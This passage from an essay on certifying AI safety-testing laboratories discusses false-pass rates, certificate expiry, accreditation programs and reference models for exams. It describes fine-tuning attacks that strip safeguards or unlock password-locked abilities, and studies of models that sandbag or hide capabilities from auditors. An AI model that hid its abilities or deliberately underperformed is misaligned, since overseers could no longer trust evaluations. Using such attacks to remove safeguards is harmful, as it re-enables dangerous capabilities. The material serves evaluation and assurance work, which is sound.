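|---|---|---|
| Passes that are false | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that outsiders find and publish the break | 10% | 60% |
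| Expected later-break rate | 3% | 6% |

Laboratory A is three times as likely to pass a weak model, yet it looks twice as good because few people try to attack the models it tests. A laboratory that cared about its rate would have a reason to seek out obscure clients.

Rewards could attract more attackers. Drimer and colleagues proposed $10,000 or $100,000 for each weakness, depending on the assurance level. The certification bodies would pay, so that they would lose money when the laboratories they oversee were careless. Rewards should work better for open-weight models than for terminals, because anyone can download a model and attack it. But attackers would probably still focus on famous models. Random repeat tests by a second laboratory are a fairer basis for comparison, because every pass is equally likely to be checked.

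The other serious problem is that a laboratory passes too few models to show how often it misses attacks. Suppose it passes eight a year. If outsiders break none of them, the true share they could break might still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. If they break two, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 65%. Reliably telling a laboratory with a 10% rate from one with a 30% rate would take about 62 passes from each, or nearly eight years of work.

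The later-break rate is therefore a poor way to rank laboratories, at least for the first few years. It's more useful for deciding when to investigate one. If a well-known attack breaks even one model that a laboratory passed, that's a good reason to check the laboratory's records to see whether the staff tried that attack and, if so, why it failed.

### How long a finding should last

A correct pass can become out of date, because a safeguard that withstands every attack known today may fail against one invented next month. The table shows the chance that a certificate is still sound, assuming that it was sound at the start and that the risk of a new attack within the budget stays the same each month.

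| Monthly risk of a new attack | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% |

A reader who wants at least an 80% chance that the certificate is still sound could rely on it for 22 months if the monthly risk is 1%, but only four months if it is 5%. The true risk for fine-tuning attacks is uncertain. TAR and other tamper-resistance defenses failed quickly, which suggests that the risk is closer to the higher rates in the table, although many of those defenses were weak from the start. Six months seems a reasonable first guess for how long a certificate should be valid, and the certification body could extend that if few certified models break.

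A finding that a laboratory is competent also becomes less reliable as staff leave and new attacks appear. A short practical test every six months would be more useful than a longer assessment every two years, which is NVLAP's usual interval.

If someone publishes an attack that works on a certain kind of safeguard, the certification body should have it run on every certified model with a similar safeguard, without waiting for the next scheduled reassessment. This would often take little work, because the code would already exist. If the attack was public before the laboratory tested the model, the certification body should re-examine the laboratory as well.

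A certificate's expiry doesn't affect copies of the model already in use. Roche notes that most chips with the EUCLEAK flaw can't receive new code and will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. Expiry mainly helps people who are still choosing a model, and it discourages developers from advertising a result that nobody has checked recently.

Frequent reassessment also achieves little if the laboratory repeats the same work. According to Roche's list, one Infineon chip design received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024, and every evaluation missed the flaw. A laboratory reassessing a model should therefore test it against the attacks published since the previous assessment.

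## Accreditation programs for AI testers

In 2026, the cybersecurity body CREST and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began accrediting companies that test AI systems. Neither organization's public description mentions retraining a model's weights or a task like the FIPS 140 proficiency artifact, in which the applicant must find faults the examiner already knows about. As far as the public criteria show, a company could hold both accreditations without ever carrying out a fine-tuning attack.

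### Why buyers want someone to check the testers

Companies that buy AI tests often can't tell which testers are competent. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026), the AI Verify Foundation gave this as a reason for its program and pointed out that there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. *Testing the testers*, from Compare the Cloud, describes the same difficulty in cybersecurity. An experienced tester of ordinary software may never have encountered prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into text that an AI system reads.

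The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) calls the quality of AI assurance services in the UK "currently unclear". Certificates in AI assurance skills existed, but UKAS had not accredited any of the organizations that issued them. BSI (2025) mentions worries about a "wild west" of AI audit providers.

Most of these complaints come from organizations that stand to benefit from accreditation. CREST and the AI Verify Foundation were launching accreditations, and BSI was announcing that it had just gained one. The complaints are probably still right, because *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) also warns that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality, and its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry group of AI developers with no accreditation to sell. Figures on how often buyers hire a weak tester would strengthen the case, as the repeat measurements did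 for Gujarat's pollution auditors.

### CREST and Singapore

CREST has two AI accreditations that are easy to confuse. The first opened in July 2026 and covers how a company uses AI in its own penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a client's systems. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reports that 69% of the companies that sell such tests already use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten companies to meet the accreditation's requirements. A company on that list may be good at using AI to test a bank's website but have no experience attacking an AI model.

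The second, Security Testing of AI, opened in August and covers tests of clients' AI systems. This table compares it with the Singapore program.

| | CREST: Security Testing of AI | Singapore: AI Tester Accreditation Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Cybersecurity companies that hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time | Companies that sell technical tests of generative AI applications and commit to doing business in Singapore |
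| What the examiner looks at | Expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind conclusions | Each claimed testing service, plus track record, finances and capacity |
| Known-answer task | None in the public description | None in the public description |
| Scope | The whole AI system, including data sources, tools and connected systems | Specific testing skills, which differ between companies |
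| Changes to weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Companies accredited by mid-November 2026 | At least 4 | At least 5 |

CREST offers qualifications for individual testers, but a company can be accredited without them. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* explains that assessors judge a company's staff on their skills and experience, or on any qualifications they hold. A known-answer task would be easy to add to an exam for individuals, because every candidate could attack the same system. Without such a task, a company might be accredited on the basis of staff résumés, written methods and reports of earlier jobs. A report of a successful attack is good evidence of skill, but applicants would naturally submit their best ones.

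The full CREST standard may be stricter than its public description. CREST's web page lists the July rules among its published standards but not the August ones. The first four companies had their accreditation by November 11, about 11 weeks after applications opened, which is enough time for a short practical exam but not a long one. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) lists them as New Zealand-founded Capture The Bug, Cyberis Reply and CyberLab from the United Kingdom, and Swarmnetics from Singapore.

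CREST's coverage of the whole system makes sense for a company that runs a chatbot or an AI agent. Outsiders can reach the model only through that system, and a manipulated agent could leak confidential data or take harmful actions through its tools. But skill at examining prompts, plugins and data sources helps little in judging fine-tuning resistance, because the attacker works on the model alone.

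Singapore's program grew out of a government-backed "sandbox" that had tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Only one of the program's five criteria is technical. The AI Verify Foundation checks an applicant's claimed testing services against guidelines, such as a government starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It expects "clear evidence and reasonable proof of findings", which could include a demonstration, although the foundation doesn't describe one.

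The foundation may already have material for a known-answer test. If sandbox testers found faults in an application, the foundation could ask the application's owner for permission to give the unrepaired version to organizations seeking accreditation. An organization that missed most of the faults would be a doubtful candidate, even if its finances were sound.

The first five accredited companies are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). The head of the government agency behind the foundation stressed that accreditation doesn't mean a company can test every type of AI system (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). The foundation recognizes each company for particular skills, much as accreditation bodies set a laboratory's scope under ISO/IEC 17025. The foundation could therefore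 add fine-tuning attacks as another skill without redesigning the program.

Accreditation in Singapore lasts 12 months, which is sensible in a field that changes quickly. Renewal also gives the foundation a chance to update its criteria. The foundation charges no fees, so it doesn't lose income by rejecting an applicant. But it wants the market for AI testing to grow and offers accredited companies introductions to possible customers, so it has some reason to be lenient. Publishing the number of applicants it turns down would help outsiders judge how strict it is.

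The foundation also warns buyers that an accredited company's test leaves some things out, including changes made after the test and risks from integration with other companies' systems, though CREST's standard covers the integration risks at least in part. Leaving out later changes is reasonable for an application that stays on its owner's computers, because the owner controls the changes and can order another test. But someone who buys a fine-tuning test for an open-weight model is worried about the changes strangers could make after release.

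### The UK roadmap and certification of individuals

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, its term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. It could support certificates for individual practitioners, certificates for the processes they use, or accreditation for their firms. It did not consider certificates for AI products. In September 2025 it chose to begin with individuals.

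The government gave several reasons for not certifying processes first. Assurance firms tailor their work to each client and may combine several processes in one job. Good practice is still developing, so a certificate could give the false impression that experts agree on it. A certified firm might also find it harder to update its methods. The roadmap adds that certification can be slow and expensive, and cites a 2021 survey in which Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average. The comparison is loose because Common Criteria certificates cover individual products, while a firm could use a certified process on many jobs.

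The government thought it would be hard to write accreditation requirements that fit the many different services firms offer, and there were few standards for accredited firms to follow. It considered certifying firms' management systems more practical in the near term.

These objections are weaker for fine-tuning tests. An accreditation body would need requirements for only one kind of test, not for the whole market. A flexible scope would let a laboratory update its attacks without waiting for approval. The shortage of standards is a more serious problem.

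If a small laboratory's best attacker leaves, the laboratory may keep an accreditation that the attacker helped earn. Certifying individuals avoids this problem because the certificate leaves with its holder. But an individual's certificate is no evidence that the laboratory will provide enough computing power or time.

The profession the government has in mind also involves much more than attacking models. Research it carried out with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that AI auditors need to know about regulation, ethics and wider social effects, with deeper technical knowledge for some roles. *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on whether to professionalize AI assurance, likewise describes professionalization as a process that can include codes of conduct and membership bodies as well as training or certification.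 A general certificate for such a broad profession would be weak evidence that its holder could break a safeguard. A specialist certificate in attacking models would be more useful and could fit the government's plan, which already treats auditing as one specialism within a wider profession.

Progress has been slow. A consortium to develop the profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and its members include UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). It has an initial one-year term to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, describes no steps toward certification beyond these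 preparations. TechUK's *One year on* reports that all three were still under way a year after the roadmap. The consortium can't base an exam on the skills framework until the framework is ready, so it is too early to know whether candidates will ever have to find a planted weakness.

UKAS has accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI. This helps buyers who want to know that a company has responsible policies and follows them. But a well-managed developer could still release a model whose safeguard disappears after a hundred steps of fine-tuning, and the accreditation doesn't require BSI to check for this.

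For fine-tuning tests, the most promising part of the British plan may be a new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the national measurement institute, which already works on uncertainty and traceability. The Centre is part of an £11 million government fund for new assurance methods. In September 2026, the Centre asked for evidence to help decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). If it took on fine-tuning resistance, it could maintain the models and reference results that laboratories need to check their own work.

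### Assurance levels for audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes going well beyond tests of one model to audit a leading AI company as a whole, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to show readers how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

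| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of the model through an interface, and some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
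| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and company records | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with inspections of hardware and buildings | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable immediately and level 2 achievable by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027, but only with significant investment.

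The levels mostly describe how much an auditor can see and how little it has to take on trust. This matters a great deal when a company might hide something, but less for an open-weight model, because a fine-tuning laboratory starts with the access to the model that an ordinary auditor gets only at level 3. The laboratory can still fail to find an attack with that access, so "high assurance" does not mean that the best attackers tried to break the model.

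Money needn't be the main obstacle either. Just a tenth of a $300,000 fee would pay for 150 fine-tuning runs at $200 each.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on the auditors' competence. At level 3, they assume that "at least one auditor is honest and competent". They expect auditors to be accredited from level 2 upwards, but a single organization or small team can carry out a level 1 audit, with lighter rules on independence. So level 1 audits, which are the easiest to carry out today, also require the least evidence about the auditors.

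To support the higher levels, they recommend an accreditation program for auditors, with several tiers and specialty endorsements. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. An endorsement in fine-tuning attacks would work like a scope of accreditation. It would be worth much more if applicants had to break a model that the examiner knew to be breakable than if they only had to describe how they would do it.

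The rules on independence become stricter at each level. Level 2 auditors can't depend too heavily on one client for income, and they must observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, which was also one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. A newly published attack on a similar safeguard would be a reason to suspend a certificate of fine-tuning resistance until the retest.

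### How AI developers use outside testers

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may bring in outsiders to confirm its own results, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise it lacks. These tasks require different skills, so a good record in one is limited evidence of ability in another.

An assessor may confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or by examining the reasoning behind its conclusions. Repeating a test compares the results of two laboratories, and the Forum lists several reasons why they might disagree. One laboratory may have made a mistake in its code. The model may be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording, or the scoring method may be biased. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can also change the result. The outside team may also not have received exactly the same version of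 the model.

Agreement between the two teams shows only that both can run the same procedure. The Forum warns against errors in reviews of a developer's reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none.

Adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to get around a model's safeguards, is the closest of the Forum's categories to a fine-tuning test. The Forum says that its outcomes "depend heavily on tester skill, creativity, and comprehensiveness", and that even expert teams may miss new methods. It therefore advises developers to choose testers carefully, looking for qualities such as red-teaming experience and knowledge of the subject. Experience, however, is only indirect evidence that a tester will find a weakness. The Forum acknowledges that standards for qualifying or accrediting assessors are still at an early stage.

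The Forum suggests letting developers give testers a list of known vulnerabilities so that testers don't waste time finding them again. Giving the list only to the certification body could provide better evidence, because the body could use the vulnerabilities as known-answer samples, which would take almost no effort to prepare.

Suppose the developer knows of 10 weaknesses, and the testers find 12, of which 6 are on the developer's list. The testers have found 60% of the weaknesses that the developer knew about. If they are equally good at finding the rest, their 12 are about 60% of the total:

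> estimated total = 12 / 0.6 = 20

Together the two teams have found 16 different weaknesses (10 + 12 − 6) out of an estimated 20 (10 × 12 ÷ 6), so about four remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. Here the estimate of remaining weaknesses tends to be too low, which makes the testers look better than they are, because both teams are likely to find the easy weaknesses.

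This would work best for attacks through prompts, where a developer may know of many weaknesses at once. A developer that knew of a fine-tuning attack within the budget shouldn't be asking for a certificate. But a developer could still supply an earlier version of the model, along with an attack that had broken it, and the certification body could pass that version to the laboratory as if it were the one for sale. The developer would have to keep the attack secret from the laboratory, and the certification body would have to check that the attack worked.

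## Reference models for examining fine-tuning laboratories

A reference model is an AI model that an examiner prepares to test fine-tuning laboratories on a problem with a known answer. The examiner hides an ability in the model, finds an attack that restores it, and records the resources the attack used. The laboratory receives the weights but not the attack. A reference model serves the same purpose as the faulty cryptographic module in the FIPS 140 program, although the correct answer is an amount of resources instead of a list of faults.

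If the examiner's attack succeeds with a budget of R, a laboratory that passes the model at a budget of R or more has given a false pass, and the examiner can prove it by running the attack.

The examiner can't prepare a model that is certain to resist every attack within the budget, because nobody can prove that every such attack would fail. The closest substitute is a control model that never had the ability, so there is nothing to recover, but it also has no safeguard to test. A panel of reference models can therefore show whether a laboratory breaks weak safeguards, but it can't show whether the laboratory would correctly pass a strong one.

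### Password-locked models

Researchers already make models with hidden abilities, mostly to study whether an AI system could conceal what it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker one. For programming problems, a coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. Testing a model with the password proves that the ability is still in the weights and measures how large it is.

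The team then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. For long answers, such as computer programs, a single correct example often brought back most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

Locks like these would be a poor test of laboratories, since almost any laboratory could remove them. They may also be easier to remove than locks that arise naturally. In a toy experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock models locked from the start of training as to unlock models locked afterwards.

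Later work offers more variety. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 locked models, which cover 12 combinations of three base models and four kinds of lock. Most differ from another model in the set only in their random seed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers five kinds of lock and measures recovery on questions not used in the attack. But for password locks, its method uses recordings of the model's internal activity with the password present, which a laboratory under examination wouldn't have.

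A model that is hard to unlock may be the most useful successor for an examiner. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a model to report easy security flaws in computer code and conceal hard ones. They argue that success against an easily unlocked model is better evidence of the model's weakness than of the method's strength. They used TAR, the defense that Qi and colleagues broke, to make their model resist unlocking by training.

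After two steps of training on a weaker model's answers to similar problems, an ordinary password-locked model reported 61% of the hard flaws, and the new model reported 8%. When trained on unrelated conversations, the new model reported at most 14% through 384 steps. At 512 steps it reported 40%, so a laboratory that stopped at 384 would have passed it. With more training, its answers became incoherent.

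Finke and colleagues also require evidence that the model still has the ability, since an attack could fail because the ability is gone. Their evidence is the model's written reasoning, which named the withheld flaws about as often as the original model's did. An examiner couldn't use this model unchanged, because a laboratory with the weights could read the same reasoning and turn it into training examples.

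The sample also has to remain a working model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) includes general ability among its criteria. It lists several well-known models with planted behaviors whose makers reported how often the behavior appeared but not whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. An examiner should measure both. Otherwise, a laboratory may fail because the sample was already damaged.

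### Recovering an ability or teaching it anew

A criminal doesn't care whether an attack recovers hidden knowledge or teaches it from scratch. Either way, the invented certificate is false if $5,000 of training on public text raises the score above 35%. An exam, however, has to distinguish recovery from teaching, because a laboratory can teach a model the answers with good training data without being able to undo a safeguard.

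The amount of training an attack needs is a poor guide to which of the two happened. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares a model that had supposedly unlearned medicine with models that never saw much of it. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) of medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with an ordinary model. When the developers had removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, the model needed 13 times as many as the unlearned one.

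Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a better test. They divided facts into groups that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They trained the model on 628 of the facts it had supposedly forgotten and tested it on 157 others. If its accuracy on those 157 recovers, it must have known them already, because the training couldn't have taught them. They measured

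> recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

with both models receiving the same extra training first. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried.

Giving both models the same training matters because an attack can damage an ability as well as unlock it. When Finke and colleagues trained their original, unlocked model for 64 steps on a weaker model's conversations, the share of hard flaws it reported fell from 71% to 32%. A fully unlocked model that had been through the same training would therefore seem half locked if it were compared with the original model's 71% from before training.

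A control model should receive the same fine-tuning as the model being tested. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, by comparing the attacked system with a retrained one that receives the same fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten answers can return even after training on same-format questions about different people or things.

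Fictional facts make cleaner controls than real ones, because a model may be able to work out some real facts. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and trained a model on most of the list, which it had never seen before. The model answered at most 31.2% of the rest correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), which used real biology facts, answers changed from wrong to right for 22 of the 379 facts that were absent from the fine-tuning data, mostly where the model already had some trace of the answer.

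Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

> I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The equation means that a different correct answer would not have predictably changed the weights after unlearning. This is hard to prove for a model that once knew the answer, but an examiner can guarantee it for a control by finishing the control's training before drawing the fictional birth years at random.

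### Models trained on filtered data

A panel would also benefit from controls for real scientific knowledge, because fictional facts differ greatly from dangerous biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models share a design and were trained on the same amount of text, so the unfiltered one shows what knowledge the filtered ones would probably have had without filtering.

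The attacks consisted of up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), or 34 GPU-hours. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defenses added after training.

These models are only near-controls, because a filter can miss documents and ordinary biology overlaps with dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that other attacks might work better, so an examiner can't treat the filtered models as proven resistant. Every defense failed when the team combined fine-tuning with a prompt containing a passage that gave the answer. An exam should forbid such prompts, since they supply the knowledge instead of recovering it. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that giving a model a French-English dictionary in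 its prompt doesn't show that it can translate.

A later experiment seems to show much less resistance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. The model then needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When they also suppressed medical knowledge throughout training, the model needed 2.09 million.

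The model was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but the difference in how performance was measured may matter more. A model can probably learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. An examiner should therefore test whether the model can answer questions rather than how well it predicts text.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. On the full set, an attack that taught a model to choose the longest answer would raise its score above the invented certificate's 35% ceiling without recovering any biology knowledge. Examiners and anyone writing a certificate should drop such questions too.

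Training data can also cost far more than computing. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the 34 GPU-hours would cost about $100, while the WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. If laboratories had to find their own data, the exam would partly measure their budgets. The examiner should give every laboratory the same training facts and keep the test facts secret.

### A blind test with five models

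The closest thing to a full exam so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute and two partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another, without knowing how they were made, decided which were sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. The format follows an earlier blind audit by Marks and colleagues (2025) of a model with a hidden objective, but adds harmless models as decoys.

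The testers had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with it. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
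| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The testers got one model right at first and two after they could train. Their percentages may not be their honest beliefs, because the rules required at least 90% for a locked model and at most 50% for a harmless one, and Taylor and colleagues think the testers probably exaggerated to improve their chances of winning. An exam for fine-tuning laboratories could avoid this problem by scoring laboratories on the abilities they recover, not the confidence they state.

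Training on a single correct example unlocked Cedar. The same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but the testers ran out of time before they could try it on the hacking challenges. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain may have come from teaching Oak new skills. Training also raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, although Baobab was hiding nothing. Without a comparable control, an examiner could easily mistake such gains for the recovery of hidden abilities.

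The results show that an examiner can run a blind test with time limits, secret answers and decoys, and that capable testers can do badly on it. They come from too few models, and only one team of testers, to provide a reliable detection rate.

### A sample panel

A panel for a fine-tuning laboratory could use harmless or fictional knowledge throughout, so that a leaked sample would endanger nobody. Here is one possible set of twelve models, with two of each kind:

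| Kind of model | What it hides | How the examiner knows the ability is there |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Advice on beekeeping | An earlier version gives the advice |
| Password lock | Skill at mathematics | The password unlocks it |
| Unlearned real facts | Years of historical events | Training on some years restores others |
| Hidden fictional facts | Birth years of invented people | The layers that store the facts are unchanged |
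| Tamper-resistant lock | Skill at finding bugs in code | The password unlocks it |
| Control | Nothing | The examiner drew the facts after training ended |

Deeb and Roger have already built a model with hidden fictional facts. They taught it made-up birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays it was meant to keep was 82%. Since the second step left the first half unchanged, the hidden birthdays must still have been in the weights, and retraining on some of them soon raised accuracy on the other hidden ones to 83%.

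A password or an unchanged layer proves that the ability exists, but not that fine-tuning can recover it, so the examiner also needs a working attack for each of the ten models that hide an ability. The examiner can start with the attacks in TamperBench. If one of them works on a model with its usual settings, that model is an easy sample, and the examiner should balance it with samples that require a new approach.

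The controls also make the exam more realistic. If laboratories knew that every sample was breakable, they would never have to decide when to give up, which is the hardest decision on a real job.

Every laboratory should get its own fictional facts, so that copying another laboratory's answers doesn't help. Twelve models are still a small panel, and even a laboratory that broke all ten of the models that hide something could miss a quarter or more of breakable models.

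### Scoring the laboratory's cost

The examiner first has to define success. A reasonable measure is the share of the hidden ability that the attack recovered:

> recovered share = (attacked model − control) ÷ (original model − control)

All three models receive the same training, then answer test questions that the laboratory hasn't seen. If the control scores 30%, the original 90% and the attacked model 78%, the laboratory has recovered 80% of the ability. The examiner might require 80% recovery, with at least 90% of general ability intact.

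The cost of reaching that level can then be turned into a z-score:

> score = log₁₀(laboratory's cost ÷ reference cost) ÷ σ

The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios, so taking twice as long and taking half as long shift the score by equal amounts in opposite directions. The table assumes a reference value of 10 GPU-hours and a σ of 0.3, which corresponds to a factor of about two.

| Result | Score |
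|---|---|
| Success after 5 GPU-hours | −1.0 |
| Success after 10 | 0 |
| Success after 20 | 1.0 |
| Success after 80 | 3.0 |
| No success after 20 | Above 1.0 |
| No success after 80 | Above 3.0 |

Under the usual limits for z-scores, 40 GPU-hours would be a reason to look for a cause and 80 would call for corrective action.

When a laboratory fails to break a model, the result gives only a lower bound on the GPU-hours it would need, since it might have succeeded an hour later or never. Treating that bound as an exact score would reward giving up. A laboratory that broke one model after 10 GPU-hours and abandoned another after 10 would have an average of 0 and would appear to match the examiner perfectly. The rules should therefore require the laboratory to continue until it succeeds or reaches 80 GPU-hours. Even if it spent 80 GPU-hours on each of the twelve models, the computing would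 cost less than $3,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

The reference compute has to include the search for the attack. An examiner who knows the weakness needs only one run, say 10 GPU-hours. A laboratory that finds the same attack on its eighth setting uses 80 GPU-hours and scores 3, although its attack is just as good. A fairer method would be to pay a few outside teams to attack the sample without telling them the weakness, use their typical total as the reference compute, and base σ on how much their totals vary. The compute for the successful run should appear separately.

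GPU-hours also leave out human effort, so the examiner should record staff hours too, as Taylor and colleagues did. Otherwise, a laboratory could score well by having ten people study the model for a month before running anything.

A laboratory may beat the reference. If it succeeds after 4 GPU-hours, it scores −1.3, and the examiner should repeat the attack and then lower the reference to 4 GPU-hours. A laboratory that takes 20 GPU-hours would then score 2.3 instead of 1.0. The new reference should apply from the next round, since reopening old results would be unfair. An attack that needs even fewer GPU-hours may exist, so a score of 0 shows only that the laboratory matched the best result the examiner knows about.

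### A staff exam and blind repeats

The panel tests a whole laboratory, so one gifted attacker could earn a good score for everyone. A practical exam would test people separately. Each candidate could get a model with a locked ability, a fixed amount of compute, and two days to recover the ability and explain why the attack worked.

Finke and colleagues built their model in stages, which could serve as exam problems of increasing difficulty. After the first stage, an AI system could draw out 45% of the hard flaws by questioning the model for ten turns. After the second, questioning drew out none, but short training runs still recovered 23% to 43%. The final version mostly resisted both. A candidate given one of the three versions at random would have to work out which kind of attack to use instead of following a fixed procedure.

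To compare exam work with ordinary work, the certification body could later send the laboratory a similar model as a normal commission. If the laboratory overcame the exam model's resistance in 15 GPU-hours but gave up on the commissioned one after 60, it did at least four times worse when it didn't know anyone was checking.

A blind sample would be difficult to disguise as ordinary work. Clients don't commission tests of whether a model knows the birthdays of invented people, so the sample needs a realistic subject and a cooperative developer. A laboratory might also recognize the public model that the examiner started from and could then compare the two sets of weights to see what had changed. Taylor and colleagues banned their testers from trying to identify the original models. A certification body can't impose that ban without revealing the test, so it would need an original model that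 the developer has never released.

### From the panel to paid work

A good panel score is useful only if it predicts how well the laboratory will do on real models. The prediction depends on three assumptions:

1. Planted weaknesses resemble real ones.
2. Skill at breaking the safeguards in the panel carries over to new ones.
3. The laboratory tries as hard on paid work as it does in the exam.

The evidence is mixed on whether reference models resemble ordinary ones. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock may follow a simple rule, while natural hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways. Taylor and colleagues likewise suspect that password-locked models are easier to unlock. But planted knowledge can be harder to recover than knowledge from the original training. Deeb and Roger taught a model fictional birthdays and then applied three unlearning methods.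 For two of the methods, their attack recovered less than 35%, compared with 88% or more for facts from the original training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also reports that, in models that handle images and text, knowledge from fine-tuning collapses much faster during unlearning than knowledge from the original training.

An examiner could make a sample too easy by hiding an ability behind a shallow lock, or could accidentally erase the ability instead of hiding it. The best remedy is to include samples that hide real knowledge from the model's original training behind defenses that developers actually use. Testing every sample with an attack known to work would catch accidental erasures.

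The second assumption looks weaker, because success on an easy panel didn't guarantee success on a harder one in Taylor and colleagues' study. In a practice round with simpler models, the testers caught one of two locked models and wrongly flagged none of the three harmless ones. In the main game, they at first missed Cedar and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

If a laboratory breaks 90% of breakable models with familiar safeguards but only 40% of breakable models with new ones, its failure to break a new safeguard is weak evidence of resistance. The set of reference models should include at least one with an unpublished safeguard in every round, with a separate score for such models. Accreditation based only on familiar safeguards shouldn't cover new ones.

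Effort is easier to check. The certification body can use the laboratory's records to see whether it spent 80 GPU-hours on each exam sample but only 15 on a typical client's model. Blind repeats would also catch careless work that takes many hours. But a laboratory can run out of time or computing even in an exam, as happened with Oak, so the contract for paid work should allow at least as much of both as the panel did.

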